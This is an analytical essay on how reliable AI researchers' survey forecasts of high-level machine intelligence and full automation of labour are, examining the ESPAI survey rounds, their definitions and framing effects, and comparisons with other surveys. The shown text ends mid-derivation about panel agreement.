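# How reliable are expert forecasts of high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour?

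## What the surveys ask and what they have found

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) both describe a future in which machines could do all human work better and more cheaply than people. Nobody has an accepted method for calculating when either will arrive, so much of the discussion relies on what AI researchers expect. One long-running source for their expectations is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2016 round, the combined answers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, and by the 2024 round that date had moved to 2042. The 2024 answers gave FAOL an even chance of arriving by 2098, even though it sounds like nearly the same thing as HLMI.

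These surveys record each respondent's judgement as a year or a probability, whether it comes from a worked-out model of AI progress or only an impression. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the strength of expert surveys is that they capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of the technical work. The weaknesses it lists include that optimists may be overrepresented among people who enter the field, and that answers shift with the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper of October 2025 on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts highly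 reliable and would treat them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

### Tasks, occupations and feasibility

Respondents asked about HLMI read that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is defined in terms of occupations instead of tasks. An occupation becomes fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable".

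These conditions are demanding. "Unaided" excludes a system that outperforms doctors only while a doctor checks its work. A machine that operates as well as a surgeon but costs ten times as much also fails, because it has to be both better and cheaper. The word "every" (or "all") probably pushes the dates back the most, since failing at a single task is enough to delay HLMI. A respondent could consistently expect machines to handle nearly all office work by 2035 and still give a date for HLMI late in the century. AI Impacts made one exception: it told respondents to ignore aspects of a task or an occupation in which being human is itself the advantage, and gave the example of being accepted as a member of a jury.

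Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Something is feasible if machines could do it, whether or not anyone uses them for it. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or translating speech, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ..." if it chose to. The FAOL definition likewise requires only that machines *could be built* to do each job.

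The FAOL date is a forecast of when every occupation could be automated, not of when people will stop having jobs, which also depends on law, investment and what customers will accept. If driverless lorries could carry freight everywhere more safely and cheaply than human drivers, but governments banned them, lorry driving would count as fully automatable even though every driver still had a job. Machines could also displace a large share of workers decades before FAOL, because FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable.

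How do the two events relate? An occupation is, on the most natural reading, a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every bundle of tasks too, and HLMI then brings FAOL with it. The implication is weaker in the other direction, because some tasks may belong to nobody's job. In terms of probability, for any year *t*,

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*),

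and a consistent forecaster who accepts this reading should therefore date FAOL no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues put it a little more cautiously, saying that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. The researchers' combined answers have run the other way in all four rounds, with FAOL more than half a century *after* HLMI.

The HLMI dates also depend on a condition that people who quote them tend to leave out. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a forecaster who thinks a great war or a lasting ban on AI research is likely would give a later date without this assumption. The FAOL questions did not include it.

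### What a 50% date is

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 70. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three points to show how that person's probability rises over time, then averages all respondents' curves to produce the aggregate forecast. The 50% date is the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

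A forecast of "a 50% chance by 2047" puts half of the probability after 2047, some of it very long after, and a good deal of it well before. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a gap of twenty years. For FAOL, they report 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, a gap of nearly eighty years. Newspapers often shorten the HLMI forecast to "experts expect it in 2047", which leaves out most of this information. No single outcome can refute such a forecast, since a 50% date of 2047 is compatible with HLMI arriving in 2035 or in 2060.

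The 50% date is also easily confused with the median answer, the middle one when all the answers are put in order. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, gives median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median answer for a 50% chance was therefore 2116, 20 years earlier than the 50% date of 2136 from the averaged curve.

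### The four rounds

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite based on their publications. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and wrote individually to every author whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. The organisers described the topic only vaguely in the invitation, as the future of AI progress, and paid respondents, so that the answers would not come mainly from people with strong views on the subject.

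AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the 2024 round of the survey. Earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. About 17% of those invited took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The most detailed figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

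The 2022 and 2023 results are probably comparable despite the enlarged pool. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the earlier rounds, held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The questions also stayed almost entirely the same from round to round, apart from additions and small edits to keep the task descriptions accurate.

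In each round, a computer randomly assigns each respondent some of the questions, and one version of any question that has several. In 2023 each respondent forecast only four of the 39 narrower tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. For human-level performance, some participants were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). There were 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

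The surveys also randomly split respondents in half for all questions about timing. One half gets the fixed-years format, which asks how likely a milestone is to be reached by certain future years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead). The other half gets the fixed-probabilities format, which asks how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person keeps the same format throughout, to limit confusion, and the published dates combine answers from both halves.

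Assigning questions at random keeps the survey short, and the few hundred people who see a given question are still a fair sample of everyone who took part, though not necessarily of everyone invited. It also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If two random groups read different versions of essentially the same question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from how the question was put, which psychologists call a framing effect. The HLMI and FAOL dates, which are decades apart, came from separate groups drawn from the same population, so the gap is not due to individuals contradicting themselves.

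### The dates so far

The table gives the 50% dates from the aggregate forecast in each round. "Years away" counts from the year of the survey.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI: 50% date | Years away | FAOL: 50% date | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 (June to August) | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 (October) | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
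| 2024 (December) | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 dates are second-hand, from Portfolio's account of the results. AI Impacts published that round only in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting the answers, so even the newest figures in the table show what researchers thought before 2025.

Reports on the 2022 round give two dates for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first report on that round, put the 50% point 37 years away and gave the date as 2059, which Portfolio also uses. The journal paper gives 2060 in its results but keeps the figure of 37 years elsewhere, and its main text doesn't explain the change. Rounding would explain it if the curve crossed 50% a little more than 37 years after the summer of 2022. The difference is minor,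 but it determines whether the HLMI date moved by one year or two between 2016 and 2022.

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast time remaining until HLMI fell by 27 years. Eight of those years reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 came from the forecast date moving earlier. Nearly all of that revision came after the summer of 2022. The date moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023 and another five by the end of 2024.

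The FAOL date moved less steadily, shifting 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. Some of the jump to 2164 may be noise, since the 2022 round was fairly small and only some of its respondents answered on FAOL. The 2023 drop is harder to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities question, using Yuen's test, which limits the influence of extreme answers. If opinion had not moved, a difference this large would turn up in about one in 200 samples for FAOL and about one in 10,000 for HLMI.

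So researchers did change their minds on both questions after 2022. Their new forecasts may not be more accurate than the old ones, however, and we still need to know whether the dates are biased and what the revisions mean.

Forecasts are biased if they tend to miss in the same direction, either too early or too late. Nobody can yet check the HLMI and FAOL dates for bias directly, because neither event has happened, so the evidence has to be indirect. Some of it comes from the survey itself, where dates that move by decades when the wording changes cannot all be right. Other evidence comes from older predictions about AI and from the same researchers' forecasts for milestones, which are narrower achievements such as writing a good school essay or winning a video game. Some of those milestone forecasts can already be checked.

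The researchers' earlier forecasts may have been reasonable at the time and then revised in light of new evidence. The 2023 round, for example, was the first after the launch of ChatGPT. Alternatively, the earlier forecasts may have been too late all along, and the researchers are still catching up. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they are catching up. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round since the first, but that is only three moves, one of them tiny. FAOL moved later in 2022, as did most of the narrower tasks. Researchers in the later rounds put 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 further off than their predecessors had.

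## Asking about tasks or about occupations

No other change of wording that AI Impacts has tried moves the dates as far as the switch from tasks to occupations. In 2016 the 50% date for FAOL came 75 years after the one for HLMI. The gap grew to 104 years in 2022, then shrank to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. That looks like convergence, but both dates were also getting closer to the present. Counted from the time of the survey, FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and has been about four times as far away in every round since. (The 2022 gap uses the HLMI date of 2060. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues attribute the change from the original 2059 to small revisions of their code and data cleaning.)

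The 10% dates follow much the same pattern. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 answers put a 10% chance of HLMI 7 years away and a 10% chance of FAOL 28 years away. The 2023 answers put them 4 and 14 years away. So the FAOL answers look roughly like the HLMI answers multiplied by some factor, rather than the HLMI answers plus a fixed delay. If respondents thought that jobs would become automatable seventy years after tasks did, whenever that was, the 10% dates would also be about seventy years apart, but in 2023 they were ten years apart.

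### From every task to every job

AI Impacts wrote the FAOL question as another way of asking about HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists it among several framings of the HLMI forecast and calls the two questions "logically similar". The argument that HLMI brings FAOL with it has three premises:

1. When HLMI arrives, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
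2. Every occupation consists of tasks.
3. If machines can do each task in an occupation better and more cheaply than people, they can do the whole occupation better and more cheaply.

Premise 1 is just the definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other two. Someone might reject premise 2 by arguing that an occupation consists of more than tasks. A head teacher draws up timetables, manages budgets and watches lessons, but also has to know which of these matters most today and be the person whom parents hold responsible. Deciding what to do next is also a task, unless we use the word very narrowly. Being answerable to parents is harder to call a task, but insofar as it depends on the head teacher being human, respondents should ignore it under both definitions. To reject premise 2, someone would need a part of a job that is neither a task nor an advantage of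 being human, and it is hard to think of one.

Premise 3 could fail if machines outperformed people at each part of a job but not at the whole job. Suppose a hospital had separate machines for diagnosing, operating and talking to the family, each better and cheaper than a surgeon at its part. Passing the patient and the information between them might cost more than the machines saved. But coordination is also work that people do now, so HLMI covers it. Combining the machines would probably take time even once each one existed, but FAOL only requires that machines *could be built* to do the job, and it is difficult to see why combining them should take seventy years.

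Grace and colleagues also mention that an occupation may itself be a complex task, which would be a more direct link. If "do a surgeon's job" is a task, HLMI already covers it, and premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary. To block this argument, one has to read "task" narrowly, as a bounded piece of work like transcribing a recording. The HLMI definition neither specifies this reading nor rules it out, and the preprint concedes that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

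The implication can be denied, but doing so leads to a strange picture of the future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks what respondents imagine happening after 2047. If the combined answers were right, machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations and still be unable to do at least one occupation.

### The two blocks of questions

People in the HLMI group go almost straight from the definition to their forecast. For the FAOL group, AI Impacts first explains what makes an occupation fully automatable, then asks for forecasts on four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Respondents next think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast when that will happen. They have therefore considered five particular jobs, including one they picked because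 it seemed hard to automate, before they forecast FAOL. Unlike the HLMI group, they are not told to assume that science continues undisturbed.

AI Impacts also introduced a difference between the questions by mistake. In the half of the sample that gives probabilities for fixed years, the HLMI question uses 10, 20 and 40 years, and the questions about occupations use 10, 20 and 50. This cannot explain much of the gap, because the other half is not given any years, and in 2016 the median respondent in that half still put an even chance of FAOL a century away.

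The sequence of questions puts a constraint on a careful respondent. FAOL arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable, so for any occupation *i* and any year *t*,

P(FAOL by *t*) ≤ P(occupation *i* is automatable by *t*).

A respondent who has just given AI research a 50% chance of being automatable in 80 years cannot consistently give an earlier 50% date for FAOL. Likewise, the 50% date for HLMI cannot consistently be earlier than the 50% date for the hardest task, but the HLMI questions do not require respondents to name a hard task.

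This constraint was already enough to produce a gap in 2016, when respondents put one job, AI researcher, decades later than HLMI, which covers "every task". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* breaks the answers down by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Depending on the region, truck driving was 10 to 13 years away, retail sales 10 to 20 and surgery 31 to 46. For AI researcher, the 50% date was 80 years away among Europeans, 109 among Asians and 124 among North Americans. HLMI was 45 years away in the sample as a whole. In the 2023 round, respondents put both surgeon and AI researcher later than HLMI.

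Respondents who had studied in Asia even violated the constraint, putting FAOL 104 years away and the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, so a five-year reversal in one region is probably noise.

### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They were still unsure after the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), though they thought the different definitions and wording might contribute. Their preprint has the fullest list of possible explanations, and the published data allow a rough test of each.

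One possible explanation is that FAOL respondents anchor on the hardest job, starting from the date they have just given for the last occupation and putting FAOL there or a bit later. The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average answer for a 50% probability, after trimming extreme values, fell by 38 years for FAOL and 32 for the last occupation. It fell by 22 years for AI researcher, six for surgeon and three for retail salesperson, and did not fall for truck driver. The change for FAOL was therefore closer to those for the hard jobs than to those for the easy ones. This comparison is imprecise, because the confidence interval for the fall in the last occupation runs from about 5 to 59 years.

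Anchoring usually means that an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Here the number is relevant, because FAOL can't come before the last occupation is automated, and a consistent person would answer in much the same way. This explanation leaves open why the HLMI group doesn't do the same. They ought to be thinking about the hardest task, and if they are, they seem to think it is much easier to automate than the FAOL group thinks the hardest job is.

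The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a theory in 1994 that could account for this. According to their support theory, people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Splitting a general description into parts usually raises its total support, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. People give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the sum of what they give to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, because the list reminds them of causes they would have overlooked.

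For the HLMI group, incomplete automation in 2060 means that some task or other remains, which is vague and brings few obstacles to mind. The FAOL group has just been thinking about operating theatres, research labs and whichever job they named as the last to be automated, so incomplete automation in 2060 should seem more likely to them and their date should be later. Support theory predicts the direction of the gap correctly, but not its size. The usual experiments also list the parts inside the description of the event, whereas AI Impacts asks about them in earlier questions.

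The forecasts for narrower tasks allow a comparison that involves no occupations. According to the preprint, the 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of proving publishable mathematical theorems within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The second forecast is three years later than the one for machines outperforming human workers at every task. These forecasts may be consistent, since people haven't solved those problems either and a machine might not need to solve them to outperform human workers. Still, one hard task was forecast for about the same time as all tasks together, and the other for later. Unpacking would lead us to expect this, but the effect is a few years and the gap we want to explain is about seventy.

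The word "occupation" seems to make forecasts later in its own right. One of the narrower tasks was to take a research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. Respondents put this 19 years away. They put the occupation of AI researcher later than the 27 years they gave for the Millennium problems, even though writing such papers is a large part of what AI researchers do. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the task supplies the research question and a researcher has to find one. But respondents also know this job from the inside and can list everything it involves, which they can't do for "every task", so here having a fuller mental picture of the job is nearly the same as the unpacking effect.

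What about the missing assumption? It could make a later date for FAOL consistent, but only for people who think a disruption likely, and we can work out how likely. Let *d* be the probability of a disruption before 2047 that is bad enough to prevent automation by then. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ (1 − *d*) × P(HLMI by 2047, given no disruption) = (1 − *d*) × 0.5.

A simple exponential curve through the 2023 dates for FAOL (10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116) gives a probability of about 16% by 2047, so *d* must be at least two-thirds for the inequality to hold. AI Impacts didn't ask how likely a disruption was, so the data can't rule this out. But the FAOL group also answered a question about truck driving without the assumption, and put its automation only about 12 years away. If they thought there was a two-thirds chance of disruption by 2047, spread evenly over the period,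 they would have had to be about 87% sure that truck driving would be automated by 2035 if no disruption occurred. The missing assumption probably explains some of the gap, but I doubt it explains most of it.

The preprint also suggests, based on testing the questions, that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". But the jobs that respondents expect to be automated last are mostly not manual, as they should be if physical work were what made the FAOL forecasts late. When Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard job categories, "Computer and Mathematical" came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and media 39. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, well before HLMI.

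The preprint's last suggestion is that people take FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the definition rules out. Respondents could make it too, since they spend only about 16 minutes on the whole survey. Similarly, thezvi suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job.

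Expectations of slow adoption may well have led some respondents to give later dates for FAOL, but they don't explain why respondents thought their own job would take so long to automate. Adoption should be slower for surgeons than for AI researchers, because regulators, hospitals and patients would all have to accept a robot surgeon, whereas an AI company could use an automated researcher as soon as it had one. Yet respondents predicted later automation for AI researchers than for surgeons in every region in 2016, and again in 2023.

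### An experiment that would separate them

In the existing data, several things change at once between the two blocks, and a better experiment would vary them independently. Some respondents would read about tasks and others about occupations. Within each group, half would first estimate when a few specific examples will be automated, including one they expect to be automated last, and the other half would go straight to the main question. Half of each of these four groups would also be told to assume that science continues.

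This makes eight versions. The 2023 round produced 2,488 usable answers on HLMI and FAOL together. The same number would give about 310 people per version, more than the 202 who answered on FAOL in 2022. If unpacking or anchoring causes the gap, asking people to date examples first should make their HLMI dates later too, and leaving the examples out should make FAOL dates much earlier. If the missing assumption causes it, the dates should depend on whether people read that assumption. Any gap that remained between tasks and occupations with everything else equal would have to come from what people understand by the two words.

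To tell anchoring from unpacking, AI Impacts could ask some respondents to name the last occupation to be automated without dating it, so that they have the obstacle in mind but no number to anchor on. To test the adoption reading, it could ask whether a job counts as fully automatable if machines could do it better and more cheaply but the law forbids them to. Respondents who answer no have misread the definition, and AI Impacts could compare their FAOL dates with everyone else's.

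Some of this can be checked without a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 answers. Anyone can count how many respondents gave FAOL the same date as the occupation they had just named.

### A third route to a date

The surveys also include questions that can be used to estimate when machines will reach human level without asking anyone to date a distant event. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest, say how long they have worked in it, and estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance it has covered since they started. AI Impacts extrapolates from these answers in a straight line. If someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the whole distance would take 25 years, with 20 still to go.

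In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

The implied time may be even shorter. A straight-line extrapolation assumes constant progress, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The formula in the paper's appendix also divides the time worked by the fraction covered, which gives the total time from the respondent's starting point, not the time remaining. If AI Impacts did not subtract the years already worked, typically about five, the median time remaining would be less than 19 years.

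This supports the HLMI forecast over the FAOL forecast, but less strongly than it appears to. The 19 years is a median, so about half of the projections reach human level later than that. HLMI also requires machines to outperform people at every task, including those in the slowest areas, and to do so more cheaply, whereas the progress question doesn't mention cost.

Grace and colleagues note, however, that some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and if one method succeeded at everything, the failure of the others wouldn't matter. They conclude that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines reach it overall, though they would be surprised if most researchers expected their own area to reach it at a very different time. I think the projection makes 93 years look odd as a reading of what these researchers believe about their own fields, but doesn't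 confirm 24 years.

### What the gap means for either date

If HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, both dates can't be good estimates of when it will happen. The 2023 dates are 69 years apart, so at least one must be about 35 years or more from the right 50% date, whatever that is. For 2024 the figure is 28 years. A larger sample would not reduce this error, because it would only measure more precisely how people respond to each wording.

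Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes in framing have large effects on the answers, even the combined answers to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. They cite a more extreme case from Karger and colleagues' 2023 study of existential risk, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included example odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think framing may affect AI researchers less, given their expertise and training with numbers, but the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts shows that it still affects them.

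One response is to keep the HLMI date and drop the FAOL date of 2116. thezvi does this, arguing that researchers are probably thinking much more clearly about HLMI, and would use 2116 only for comparison with answers to similar wording in other years. The HLMI date does fit better with what respondents say about progress in their own areas. But the FAOL group did more thinking before they answered, and we normally want forecasters to consider specific cases. If the HLMI group forgot about the hard cases, their date is the one that needs correcting. On the other hand, respondents in the FAOL block are asked to look for the job that will be automated last and are never asked what might speed automation up, which could easily make their forecasts too late. Without the experiment, I don't see how to tell which group made the bigger mistake.

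This is the main argument for pooling the two questions. AI Impacts already gives equal weight to its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats because, according to the preprint, nobody knows which is more accurate. The same reasoning applies to tasks and occupations, provided that both groups were forecasting the same event. If many FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption instead, the pooled date would not describe either event.

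Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and combining the individual curves already takes judgement. Pooling also requires the analyst to decide how much weight to give each question. AI Impacts asked more people the HLMI question in 2023, so counting every answer once would give HLMI 69% of the weight. Weighting the two questions equally would produce a later date from the same answers.

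## How other definitions change the date

The term HLMI is older than ESPAI and first meant something less demanding. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their HLMI only has to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts used the same name in 2016, but its definition covered every task instead of most professions and required machines to be cheaper as well as better. The shared name still causes mistakes. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Müller and Bostrom's definition as if it were the question behind the ESPAI dates.

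Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people and got 170 responses, with a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The median was also 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. It was 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which helps explain why the overall median matches theirs.

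In 2016, ESPAI respondents put the stricter kind of HLMI at 2061. The later date may reflect the stricter wording, the different respondents, or the three or four years between the two surveys. Putting several definitions to the same people gives better evidence, but few surveys have done this.

### How many tasks

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that employ most workers. If a few dozen common occupations, such as driving, shop work and clerical work, employ most people, machines could do the jobs of most workers and still fail at most professions.

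For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed the questionnaire. The same respondents forecast when AI systems could feasibly do 50%, 90% and 99% of all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. A different system could do each task. The median respondent put an even chance of reaching 50% of tasks 10 years away (2028), 90% 25 years away (2043) and 99% 50 years away (2068).

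Respondents therefore expected machines to take 15 years to go from 50% to 90% of tasks, and another 25 to reach 99%. The answers look more regular if we count the tasks that machines still can't do. This remainder first shrinks from 50% to 10%, which is log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 halvings, or one every six and a half years. It then shrinks from 10% to 1%, which is log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or one every seven and a half years. If it kept shrinking at the second rate, machines would reach 99.9% of tasks in 2093 and would never reach all of them. Respondents probably gave round numbers and didn't reason like this, but the pattern shows how much the date can depend on whether a definition requires "nearly all" tasks or "every" task.

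Respondents were also less certain about the higher thresholds. For 50% of tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 28.5 years for a 90% chance. For 99% of tasks, they were 25 and 99 years. Five respondents gave answers that amounted to "never" for the lowest threshold, and 15 for the highest. The dates exclude these answers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about a single, broadly capable system. This moved the median for 90% of tasks from 25 to 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, the combined curve moved from 50 to 56 years but the median did not change, perhaps because respondents already thought only a very general system could do that many tasks. Müller and Bostrom's definition also describes a single system, whereas ESPAI's refers to "machines" without specifying how many.

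For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers in 2019 when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The combined forecast of 289 authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with the same method and got 2058 for "every task". The date for the easier target was therefore two years later, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues' results suggest it should have been decades earlier.

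Forecasters may have become more cautious between 2016 and 2019, which would hide the effect of the easier target. A little evidence for this comes from 49 people in the 2016 survey who answered the "every task" question again in 2019. They gave 2076, sixteen years later than the new sample's date for the 90% target. But the group is small, and the change in its forecasts since 2016 was not statistically significant.

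The other explanation is that people pay little attention to a threshold when they see only one. "Almost every task" and "every task" may both lead respondents to give a date for human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed their thresholds on successive pages, in ascending order, so anyone who had just said 25 years for 90% of tasks had an obvious reason to give a later date for 99%. The order would also help explain why their respondents put 90% of tasks at 2043, while Zhang and colleagues' respondents put it at 2060. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents had just forecast a much easier milestone ten years away and may have worked upwards from there.

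If so, the 25-year gap between 90% and 99% overstates how much the choice of threshold would change the date in a survey that asked each respondent about only one. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign each respondent one threshold at random and compare the groups' forecasts.

### Better than which people

The definitions also differ in how well the machine has to perform. Taken literally, "as well as a typical human" is a very low standard for skilled work, since a typical human can't perform surgery at all. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession, but one expert replied that they couldn't tell what a typical human was. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the machine with the median person paid to do the task.

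A follow-up question from Müller and Bostrom gives some idea of how much later the date would be if the machine had to match the best people. They asked how likely machines were, once HLMI existed, to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. A straight line between these points reaches 50% after about 19 years. The most cited authors gave 50% within thirty years, while the AGI group gave 90%. These figures probably overstate the delay between matching typical people and matching the best, because greatly surpassing every human is harder than matching the best one.

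An older and much smaller survey suggests a shorter gap. Müller and Bostrom report that Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference. The respondents gave AI an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The sample was small and limited to people interested enough in AGI to attend a conference on it, so this is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

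### Cost and physical work

The most detailed definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes the standard as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.)

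The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it doesn't mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives

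0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. If the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it is a better figure to compare with the 50% dates from other surveys.

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than ESPAI's definition of HLMI in that the system needs no robots, can cost more than a human, and can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. It is harder to meet in that the system has to beat all but the top tenth of professionals and a company has to be selling it. Yet the LEAP date is later than 2042, the date ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI in December 2024. The higher standard of performance might explain this if ESPAI respondents took "better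 than human workers" to mean better than average ones. Otherwise, the difference probably comes more from who answered and from the need for a majority of the panel to agree.

None of these surveys has varied cost or physical work on its own, so neither effect has been measured, but we can roughly estimate the effect of cost. Suppose a system first reaches the required ability at five times the cost of human labour, LEAP's limit. It would not meet ESPAI's definition until its cost had fallen by a factor of five. That would take log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 years if the cost halved every year, and nearly 12 if it halved every five years. The cost condition therefore matters most where costs fall slowly, as they may well do for robots. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so meeting it doesn't require building capable robots or making them cheap.

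### When a panel decides

LEAP panellists forecast whether a majority of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it exists. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability that AGI exists by some year, *q* the chance that a majority agrees by then if it does, and *f* the chance that a majority agrees by then if it doesn't. A careful forecaster should answer

P(majority agrees) = *q* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

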